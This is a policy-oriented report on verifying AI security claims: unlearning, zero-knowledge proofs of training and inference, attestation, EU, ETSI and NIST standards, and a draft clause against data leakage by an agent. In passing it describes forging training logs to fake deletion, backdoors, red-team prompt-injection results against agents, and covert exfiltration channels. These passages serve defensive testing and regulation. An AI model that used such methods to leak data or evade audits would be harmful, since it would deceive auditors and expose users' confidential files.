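| Property | What refutes it | What supports it | Access the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct implementation of an encryption algorithm | One wrong output | Test vectors and a review of the code, which still miss some faults | The product, and its code for a review |
| Differential privacy with a stated ε and δ | An audit whose lower bound is above the stated ε | A proof for the training method and a check that the software follows it | The code and a chance to add canaries before training, plus the weights after every step for the strongest audits |
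| Robustness of one input within a radius | One altered input within the radius that gets a different answer | A certificate from a reliable tool or from smoothing | The weights for a verification tool, or many queries for smoothing |
| Noninterference for an agent's protected actions | Two runs that differ only in the untrusted text but lead to different protected actions | A proof or tests of the policy engine, and a review of the labels | The engine's code, the policy, the labels and a list of all tools |
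| A watermark's false-positive rate | Clearly more false alarms on human texts than the rate allows | A calculation from the way the detector uses its key | The detector, its key and a collection of human texts |
| A watermark's resistance to stated edits | Permitted edits that remove the mark more often than the limit allows | A proof for those edits, or tests with new texts and edits | The system that writes the texts, and the detector |
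| Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection at a stated rate | Attackers within the threat model who succeed more often than the limit allows | Failed attempts by skilled people and programs that adapt to the defence | Details of the defence and many queries, plus the weights if real attackers could get them |
| Absence of backdoors | One input that opens a backdoor | Evidence about how the supplier trained the model | The training code, data, records and random numbers |

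## Verifying how a model was trained, changed or run

A model's behaviour may not reveal whether a person's data has been deleted from it, just as it may not reveal a hidden backdoor. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company to erase their data. If the company has already trained a model on that data, erasing the file may leave traces in the weights. Retraining the model from the start without the person's record removes these traces, but this is very expensive for a large model, so researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

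### The definition of deletion

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), Chuan Guo and colleagues adapted the definition of differential privacy to deletion. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset and U the procedure that deletes Alice's record from the finished model. Deletion succeeds if, for every set S of possible models:

Pr[U(A(D)) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without Alice) is in S] + δ

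The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are small, the result is statistically close to a model that was never trained on Alice's record. Retraining from scratch without her record satisfies the definition with ε and δ both equal to 0.

If a company trained its model with differential privacy, it can satisfy a formal definition of unlearning without changing the model when one person asks for their data to be deleted. This is because training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without that person's data. But the bound weakens with each deletion request. If ε is 0.1 for one person, the general bound for 100 people is 10, which guarantees very little.

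Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed another method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The company splits its data at random into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete Alice's record, it retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. This deletes the record completely, but each model learns from less data, so accuracy can fall.

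### Why the final weights can't show deletion

The definition compares how likely different models are, but an inspector has only one model, which could have come from either dataset. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this.

Two batches with the same average gradient change a model's weights in the same way. Suppose a company trains a model with one weight on a batch of two records, Alice's with a gradient of 4 and Bob's with a gradient of 2. The average is 3. A batch of two other people's records, with gradients of 1 and 5, would have changed the weight by the same amount. The company could keep its model, replace the first batch with the second in its training log, and claim that it never used Alice's data.

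Real networks have too many weights for a perfect match, so Thudi and colleagues searched for batches that came close. A verifier who repeats a logged step has to allow small differences anyway, because processors round differently, and a close forgery can fall within that tolerance. The researchers concluded that the only auditable claim a company can make about deletion is that it ran a particular deletion procedure.

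Teodora Baluta and colleagues disputed part of this in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They examined training steps that the earlier method would count as forgeable and proved that no other batch gives exactly the same weights. They also found that small errors grow during the rest of training. A verifier who can repeat the training exactly could therefore catch such forgeries, but only with the log and the intermediate weights, so Thudi and colleagues' conclusion about the final weights still holds.

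Deletion checks have other weaknesses. In one kind of check, Alice hides an unusual pattern in her data before handing it over, and later tests whether the model still reacts to it. In another, the company records the steps of the deletion so that a verifier can repeat them. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Binchi Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents dishonest procedures that pass both kinds of check while keeping information from the deleted data.

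A company can honestly but wrongly report that its model has unlearned something. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods for language models that try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way of making models cheaper to run, raised this to 83%. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change. An assessor who tested only the full-precision model would have missed the knowledge that rounding restored.

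### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

A company can prove that it carried out a stated computation, instead of relying on the model's behaviour as evidence. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else, such as the model's weights.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from its data or weights. The string doesn't reveal them, but the company can't switch to different ones later without being caught. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) explains how the company then turns the computation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime. For operations that don't fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with 0, the company proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. The verifier uses random checks to confirm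 that the calculations are consistent, which takes much less work than repeating them.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between proofs of training, testing and inference (running a finished model).

| Proof of | What the company commits to | What it proves | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training data | The weights came from the stated procedure and this data | The company followed the procedure |
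| Testing | The weights | The model's score on a stated test is correct | The score |
| Inference | The weights | This reply is the model's output for this prompt | The reply came from the committed model |

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), by Thorsten Eisenhofer and colleagues, applies such proofs to deletion. The company proves that it trained the model on a committed dataset. When Alice asks the company to delete her record, it proves that it ran the unlearning procedure and that the new dataset doesn't contain the record. No proof of this kind can show that the company destroyed every copy of the old model.

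### Confidential-DPproof

Claims of differential privacy also need evidence about training. As Peng and colleagues point out, differential privacy includes no way to prove that a company applied the privacy budget it claims. A privacy audit can't prove this either, since it finds only a lower bound on the privacy loss.

Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues addressed this in *Confidential-DPproof* (2024). The protocol works roughly as follows:

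1. The company commits to its training data.
2. The company and the auditor both contribute to the random numbers, so the company can't choose convenient batches or noise.
3. The company trains with DP-SGD and proves that it selected each batch, clipped the gradients and added the noise correctly.
4. The auditor learns the certified ε and δ but sees neither the data nor the weights.

The second step would also stop a supplier from planting a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers, which is the attack in Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger theorem.

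Shamsabadi and colleagues took about 100 hours to train a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91% accurate, with a certified ε of 0.55 and a δ of 10^-5. The classifier was small because it worked on features that another network had extracted from the images, and the certificate didn't cover that network's training. For comparison, a single layer that maps 4,096 features to ten categories has about 41,000 weights, while VaultGemma has a billion.

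Proving a full training run is still not feasible for larger networks. Kaizen, by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024), takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps, with far larger batches. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research concerns inference, while training and data preparation remain underexplored.

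### Proofs of a chatbot's replies

Proofs of inference have advanced much further. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that they tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Another system, Sable, generates proofs for replies from models with about 32 billion parameters (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026).

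| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | A small image classifier | About 100 hours in total | Yes |
| Kaizen | Training | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Inference | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| Sable | Inference | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
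| FlashProve | Inference | 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |

Both 2026 systems run on one graphics processor. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much processor time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference software. The two ratios use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. FlashProve's proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 mebibytes. Sable doesn't hide the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Solberg recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

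A provider could prove only a random sample of its replies. It would commit to a log of all its replies, and an auditor would choose which ones it had to prove. If 1% of the replies came from a cheaper model, an auditor who checked 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If proving a reply takes 72 times as much computation as producing it, proving 300 takes as much as producing 21,600 replies of the same length, or about 2% of the computation needed to produce a million. The auditor would need another way to check that the log is complete.

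The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one the developer trained. Because rounding can make a model's output vary between processors, both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For one of Sable's models, the whole-number version's most likely next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time. Such differences don't necessarily make answers worse, and for two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad knowledge test. But a safety evaluation of the original wouldn't automatically apply to the whole-number version, so an assessor should test that version, since it is the one the provider has to serve.

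She should also check exactly what a proof covers. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely continuation of the text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. It doesn't check the random choices that chatbots normally make between likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers these choices and the end of the reply.

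FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the model's weights. Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match. Nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program couldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights.

### Attestation and what it must trust

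Hardware attestation takes far less computation. When a protected chip loads software, it calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she approved. She also sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign with the fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old signature. If the approved program checks the fingerprint of the model's weights before running them, the attestation covers the model too.

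In a 2024 study of Nvidia's H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the chip's protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. But an auditor who relies on this mode must trust the manufacturer's design, its management of the keys and the physical security of the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel processors and used them to forge attestations. A provider that owns the servers has the physical access this attack requires, and may be the party the auditor doesn't trust.

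Attestation can also protect an evaluator's secrets. An outside evaluator who tests a model over the internet usually has to show the test questions to the model's developer, and developers almost never hand over the weights so that the evaluator can avoid this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google wasn't allowed to see. Attestation helped keep each side's assets hidden from the other, though the auditors still had to trust Google for part of the process.

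In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at AViD, a workshop that the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in San Francisco. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, reports that proving which version of a model is running seemed technically feasible and commercially useful. Participants also discussed the limits of current attestation systems, which are generally unsuitable for the largest models because their weights take up several terabytes of memory.

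The workshop considered two further sources of evidence. An auditor can rerun a sample of requests and compare the replies, but this requires access to the weights and a way to deal with rounding differences. Sensors that measure a data centre's power use can give a rough idea of what its chips are doing. They reveal few commercial secrets and don't require trust in the operator's chips, which makes them attractive for agreements between rival states. The sensors can't identify a particular set of weights, so an auditor would have to combine them with another method. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), the event's programme, also includes the question of how to make such systems fail in ways that people can detect.

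### Which parts of the infrastructure can be verified

A signed fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. In June 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study on whether formal methods could close this gap. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), the study examined whether these methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

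The best candidates for formal verification are small components with a clear purpose. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes facilities that could protect models against the most capable state attackers. The design divides the system into separate zones and uses data diodes to make some connections one-way. It relies on formally verified protocols for communication between zones, but doesn't require anyone to prove how the model behaves.

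The size of the code is a serious constraint. The original proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including the development of tools. RAND is funding an attempt to verify code faster with AI. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the project will try to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up connections for the WireGuard encryption software. The whole kernel has tens of millions of lines. Drivers and the software that prepares models for graphics chips are also large, and they change often, so each update could require new proofs. For now, requiring proofs for the code that isolates the model, checks attestations or verifies zero-knowledge proofs would be more reasonable than requiring them for all the code on the server.

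### When a procedure guarantees the property

Proving that a company followed a procedure helps only if the procedure guarantees the property the rule requires. DP-SGD meets this condition because a theorem connects its steps to ε and δ. Retraining without Alice's record also meets it if the committed dataset lists all the training data and contains no other copy of the record. The proof can't confirm this, because a commitment fixes what the company declared and doesn't reveal what it left out.

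Other procedures offer no such guarantee. A company could prove that it ran one of the unlearning methods Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested, yet rounding the model's weights could still bring back most of the deleted knowledge. It could prove that its model scored well on a safety test even if it had trained the model on the test's questions. It could also prove that every reply came from the approved weights even if those weights contain a backdoor.

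Refusal training is the hardest case for a rule on chatbots. A company could prove that it used a particular dataset of harmful requests and followed every step of an approved training method. But no theorem bounds how often jailbreaks succeed against a model trained this way, so an assessor would still have to try to jailbreak the finished model.

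## Where formal definitions fit in current AI security rules

A company can prove that it followed a training procedure, but the proof helps a regulator only if a rule specifies the procedure or the result it should achieve. Current AI security rules consist mostly of process duties, which require a company to take certain steps, and outcome duties, which require a result described in general terms. Formal definitions would be most useful in duties with a measurable threshold, such as a limit on how often an attack may succeed. The main European, British and American documents contain almost no such thresholds for security.

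### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

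Article 15 requires resilience as an outcome but gives only part of a threat model for it. The article excludes authorised people, so it's unclear whether it covers a supplier who plants a backdoor or a customer who jailbreaks a system they have paid to use. It also doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how many attempts they get or what success rate is acceptable. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy.

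The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This precise threshold determines which models have extra duties, but not how secure those models must be.

The EU has postponed Article 15. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, even if the standards are late. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

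The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026 and concerns a process duty. It gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

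The Commission hasn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers their developers to a code of practice, but following the code gives no presumption of compliance. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* points out that the code didn't specify how to test the models. The Capgemini-led consortium, which includes France's national testing laboratory, will develop such tests for the Commission's AI Office. The tests will measure how well a model can find software vulnerabilities or help with an attack, not how well it resists attack.

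### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity duty is still a draft, prEN 18282. The standards bodies sent out this version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May 2026. Germany's public comment period ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. In mid-2026 CEN-CENELEC expected to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Even if the Commission cited it in the Official Journal the same day, providers would have less than 11 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

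The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. It is mostly structured as a process in which the provider identifies the relevant circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documents. The introduction states that the standard "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

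That caution is sensible, since no test could support such a guarantee. But a standard can make a narrower guarantee against a specified attacker, and the draft's definitions don't support one. For instance, they describe an adversarial example as an input with a "small" change that causes "significantly different and unwanted" behaviour. An assessor can't compute a robustness certificate from this definition without choosing a distance measure and a radius.

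The draft's chapter on testing has suitable places for the missing details. Part of a threat model could go in its section on "attacker knowledge assumptions", and a bound could go in its section on "acceptance criteria". The latter section shares a page with four other headings, so it has little room to set separate limits for many kinds of system. The measures for generative models take up about a page, compared with about eleven for the other threats. The standard may still change before publication, and another committee could later add numbers for a particular type of product.

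### ETSI's baseline and the UK code

ETSI's requirements come from the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025. ETSI's technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), followed in April. In December 2025 ETSI turned the specification into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced the following month. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard builds on the UK code and on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

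A European Standard isn't necessarily a harmonised one. Estonia's catalogue entry for the new ETSI standard lists no related directive or regulation, and the only harmonised standard under the AI Act so far is EN 18286. A provider can therefore follow ETSI's baseline completely and still have to show separately that its product complies with Article 15.

Most provisions in the 2025 specification are process duties. Developers must train their staff, keep an inventory of their assets, document where public training data came from and test systems before release. An inspector can check most of these from records.

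One provision sets a sweeping outcome, requiring developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No current chatbot would meet a literal reading of this duty, since skilled attackers have broken most of the defences that researchers have tested carefully. Another provision states that some risk will remain despite all controls, so an assessor will probably interpret the duty as requiring reasonable effort, which makes it a process duty in practice.

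The provision closest to a formal definition concerns authenticity. Developers must publish a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of each model component they make available to others. The recipient computes the file's hash and compares it with the published one, so the result is either pass or fail. But the provision doesn't name an algorithm or a security property. A developer could use MD5, an old hash function for which anyone can create two different files with the same hash. A dishonest developer could then have one version of a component examined and ship the other. A short requirement to use a hash function from NIST's current list would fix this.

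### Voluntary testing in the United States

NIST's documents on AI security are also voluntary. Its taxonomy describes attackers in detail but sets no acceptable level of risk. The Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It helps organisations set priorities but doesn't define how secure a product must be.

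NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In early 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents and started an initiative on agent standards.

Such a standard needs to specify who designs the attacks and how many times each one is tried, because a claim that an agent resists 90% of attacks means little without those details. In an early experiment in January 2025, the institute used AgentDojo to test an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, but a new one that a red team had developed for the model succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, because language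 models' answers are partly random.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. It would leave most details of the tests to the department, so any formal definitions would have to come from the department.

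| Document | Legal force | Main type of duty | Closest thing to a measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Outcome | Declared accuracy, with no minimum |
| prEN 18282 | None yet (draft) | Mostly process | A short section on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI's 2025 specification | Voluntary | Mostly process | A matching hash, with no named algorithm |
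| NIST's taxonomy and Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary | Vocabulary and process | None |
| CAISI's model tests | Voluntary | Testing | Measured success rates, with no limit |

### What experts rank as priorities

Experts rate formal verification as important but not as one of the best uses of limited effort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a July agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, ranks possible projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. "Establish formal verification of security properties" came ninth in importance. The agenda describes this as building provable mechanisms that prevent specific dangerous actions, such as moving data out of a system without permission. Security standards came seventh in cost-effectiveness. Neither project made the top ten on the other scale.

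The organisers first interviewed senior experts to collect ideas. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined the list and scored it. Seven other experts judged how hard each project would be. The cost-effectiveness score combined importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing. "Cost" here includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money.

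With so few people scoring, the difference between seventh and ninth place probably means little. The high rankings of two related items are more informative. Specifications for expert red-teaming came second in cost-effectiveness, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Both are closely related to formal definitions, because a red team needs a threat model and a permission framework needs a precise statement of what an agent may do.

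Several authors have a financial interest in the results. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, a startup whose products for overseeing agents align closely with the recommendations on formal verification. The paper discloses all this and reports that RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The participants produced the scores, which limits the authors' influence, but people who design a survey can still affect its results by choosing the participants and options.

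### A clause on data leakage by an agent

The agenda's example property, preventing an agent from sending out data without permission, is narrow enough for a testable clause. The draft clause below covers a company's agent that reads emails, documents or web pages from outsiders and can send data out. The "authorised list" contains the destinations the administrator has approved and any the user names in the request. The numbers are illustrative.

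| Part | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker may write anything the agent reads except the user's request, the confidential files and the administrator's settings. He knows the agent's design, may practise on a copy, and sees everything the agent sends to destinations outside the authorised list. He can't alter the software. |
| Property | What the agent sends to destinations outside the authorised list shall not depend on the contents of any file marked confidential. |
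| Parameters | Attackers with 80 hours of expert preparation shall extract no secret in 300 test tasks. Without an attack, the agent shall complete at least 70% of the same tasks. |
| Evidence | The provider shall supply a proof that the policy engine enforces the property, and evidence that every tool call goes through the engine. An independent assessor shall run the test tasks. |
| Assessor access | The assessor shall receive the engine's source code, the policy, the file markings, a list of all tools and a working copy of the agent. |
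| Revision | The provider shall repeat the assessment after changing the engine, policy or tools, and repeat the test tasks after changing the model. The standards committee shall review the numbers every year, and within 60 days of a confirmed leak from a certified agent. |

The property is a form of noninterference. Take two runs with the same request, the same text from the attacker and the same random choices by the model. If the runs differ only in what a confidential file contains, the following must hold:

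sent outside the list (file version 1) = sent outside the list (file version 2)

A policy engine can satisfy this with a simple rule. Once the agent opens a confidential file, the engine blocks every call to an unlisted destination until the task is over, and the agent then erases its memory of the task. Everything the agent sends to unlisted destinations before opening the file is the same in both runs, because it hasn't seen the contents yet, and it sends nothing to them afterwards. This holds even if the language model obeys every instruction in a malicious email.

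The rule makes the agent less useful, so the clause also requires a minimum share of completed tasks. For example, the agent couldn't read a confidential forecast and then look up a competitor's prices on the web unless the competitor's site was on the list. Even a secure design may fail the completion requirement. With its policy checks on, FIDES with GPT-4o completed an average of only 50% of AgentDojo tasks, though its policy also covered other properties.

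The test would work as follows:

1. For each task, the assessor writes a new random 20-digit number into a confidential file that the agent has to read.
2. The attackers write emails, documents or web pages for the agent to find.
3. The agent does the task, and the attackers see everything it sends outside the list.
4. The attackers win if they can name the number.

The chance of guessing the number is 1 in 10^20, so a single correct answer practically proves a leak, whether the agent sent the number openly, in code or one digit at a time through its choice of web pages. A program can decide who won by comparing two numbers, without judging harm.

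If no attack succeeds in 300 tasks, the assessor can be 95% confident that these attackers would succeed in less than about 1% of similar tasks. An agent that leaks in 0.1% of tasks would still pass about 74% of the time. The test alone is weak evidence for the property, so most of the assurance has to come from the proof. The test can catch problems that the proof doesn't cover, such as a tool that somebody forgot to connect to the engine.

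The test can also miss leaks of part of a file. An agent that reveals only whether a memo mentions a merger violates the property, but the test wouldn't detect this because the attackers wouldn't learn the 20-digit number. The assessor could instead toss a coin to choose between two versions of the memo and ask the attackers which one the agent read. Detecting an advantage of 0.1 in this game would take about 400 runs, and detecting a smaller advantage would take many more.

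The clause doesn't cover some harms. An attacker might trick the agent into sending the forecast to a colleague whose address is on the list but who shouldn't receive it. The clause also doesn't protect a file that nobody has marked as confidential.

### Comparison with ETSI's provision on leakage

The nearest provision in ETSI's specification says that developers should evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that users and operators can't "reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or the training data". It concerns data inside the model, while the draft clause concerns files that an agent reads. The difference in form matters more. ETSI's provision identifies the attackers but doesn't specify what they know, how many queries they may send, how much the model may reveal, or what a sufficient evaluation involves.

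Suppose one developer asks its model fifty times to repeat its training data, and another runs a full privacy audit with thousands of canaries. Both can claim to have followed the provision, because both have evaluated their models' outputs. ETSI also uses "should" here, which marks a recommendation in its documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement, so a developer could skip the evaluation and still meet every requirement.

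ETSI's wording applies to every kind of model, needs no update when a new attack appears, and covers leaks nobody has thought of yet. The draft clause would work best as an addition to a general duty like ETSI's, for products where a committee can agree on the details.

### Comparable claims and clear failures

Precise clauses would let buyers compare products. If two agents pass the same 300-task test with the same preparation time for the attackers, a hospital choosing between them knows that both met the same minimum. At present, one vendor may report results against old attacks and another against a skilled red team, so the second looks worse even though its report is more honest.

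Formal definitions would also make failures harder to deny. An outside researcher who extracts the number from a certified agent under the stated conditions has refuted the claim, and the vendor can't reply that she misunderstood what "resilient" meant. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, could show that a privacy program was faulty because its developers had publicly claimed a specific ε.

Vague duties matter particularly in the EU, where providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own compliance. Without an outside assessor, a provider has an incentive to interpret a vague duty in its own favor.

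### Definitions that go out of date

A precise definition can become obsolete when attackers find new methods, but even vague documents can go out of date. ETSI's specification cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, and under ETSI's rules only that edition applies, although NIST had published a new one the month before the specification came out.

In the EU, legislation has recently moved faster than standards. This counts against the usual argument for putting definitions in standards, which is that committees can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026) reports that a European standard takes about six years on average. In October the Commission proposed reforms to cut this to four. The AI Act took just over three years from proposal to publication, and the EU amended it before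 the cybersecurity standard was ready.

A better arrangement would separate the parts that change quickly from those that don't. Cryptographers have used much the same game to define secure encryption since the 1980s, while recommended key lengths have increased as computers have become faster. In the draft clause, the property could stay the same for many years, while the hours of preparation and the number of tasks go into a short annex that the committee reviews every year. The Commission's proposal would help by letting companies use some intermediate results of a committee's work to demonstrate compliance before the standard is finished. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

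Faster revision would give more power to committees that few people can observe. Requiring 300 tasks instead of 3,000 is partly a decision about how much risk the public should accept. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of the AI standards, and has questioned how transparent and inclusive the process is. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If committees published their reasons for each number, outsiders could at least challenge those reasons.

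### Effort spent on what is measurable

Companies may concentrate on the threats the test covers and neglect others. A vendor could pass the leakage test every year while doing nothing about emails that make its agent write false summaries. The Orange Book had a similar effect, because it rewarded protecting secrets and gave much less attention to data integrity.

Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping the general duty alongside the precise clause. A harmonised standard comes with an annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements they cover, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The presumption of compliance extends only to those requirements, so the annex could state that false summaries are not covered. The provider would then need other evidence on false summaries, such as red-team results. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a small security team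 that spends a month preparing for one test has a month less for everything else. A committee should therefore write precise clauses first for the threats that cause the most damage, even if other threats are easier to measure.

### False assurance

A buyer who sees "certified against data leakage" may conclude that the agent is safe with any data. The certificate covers only leaks of marked files to unlisted destinations, by an attacker who can't alter the software. Windows 2000 had the same problem, since its certificate, though respectable, assumed that users were well behaved.

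To prevent false assurance, a standard could require the first page of the certificate to state the property, the attacker and the main exclusions in plain language, and could forbid broader claims in advertising. Vague rules can also create false assurance. A vendor that follows ETSI's baseline can advertise that its system is designed to withstand adversarial attacks. That claim sounds much stronger than the draft clause and may have much less evidence behind it.

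### Cost to small firms

At an assumed rate of €200 an hour, the 80 hours of preparation alone would cost €16,000, and the provider would have to pay for the test tasks again after every model change. This expense would hardly affect a large company but might matter to a startup with five employees. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations about the coming standards, focusing on how startups and other small firms were dealing with them. DIN also charges at least €149.80 for the draft cybersecurity standard, while ETSI's standards are free.

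The proof could be much more expensive than the test, as it was for makers of A1 systems under the Orange Book. But small firms wouldn't each have to produce their own. A specialist company or an open-source project could build a policy engine and prove its properties once, and others could use it in their products, much as most software companies use existing encryption libraries. Each firm would only have to show that it had connected all its tools to the engine and set up the policy correctly. A bug in a widely used engine could affect many products, so buyers would need a quick way to find out which version each product contains.

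A regulator could also limit the clause to agents that handle sensitive data, such as medical or financial records. A fixed test might even save money for a startup that sells to hospitals. Without one, each hospital may send its own security questionnaire and hire its own testers, and the startup can't know in advance what each one will accept.
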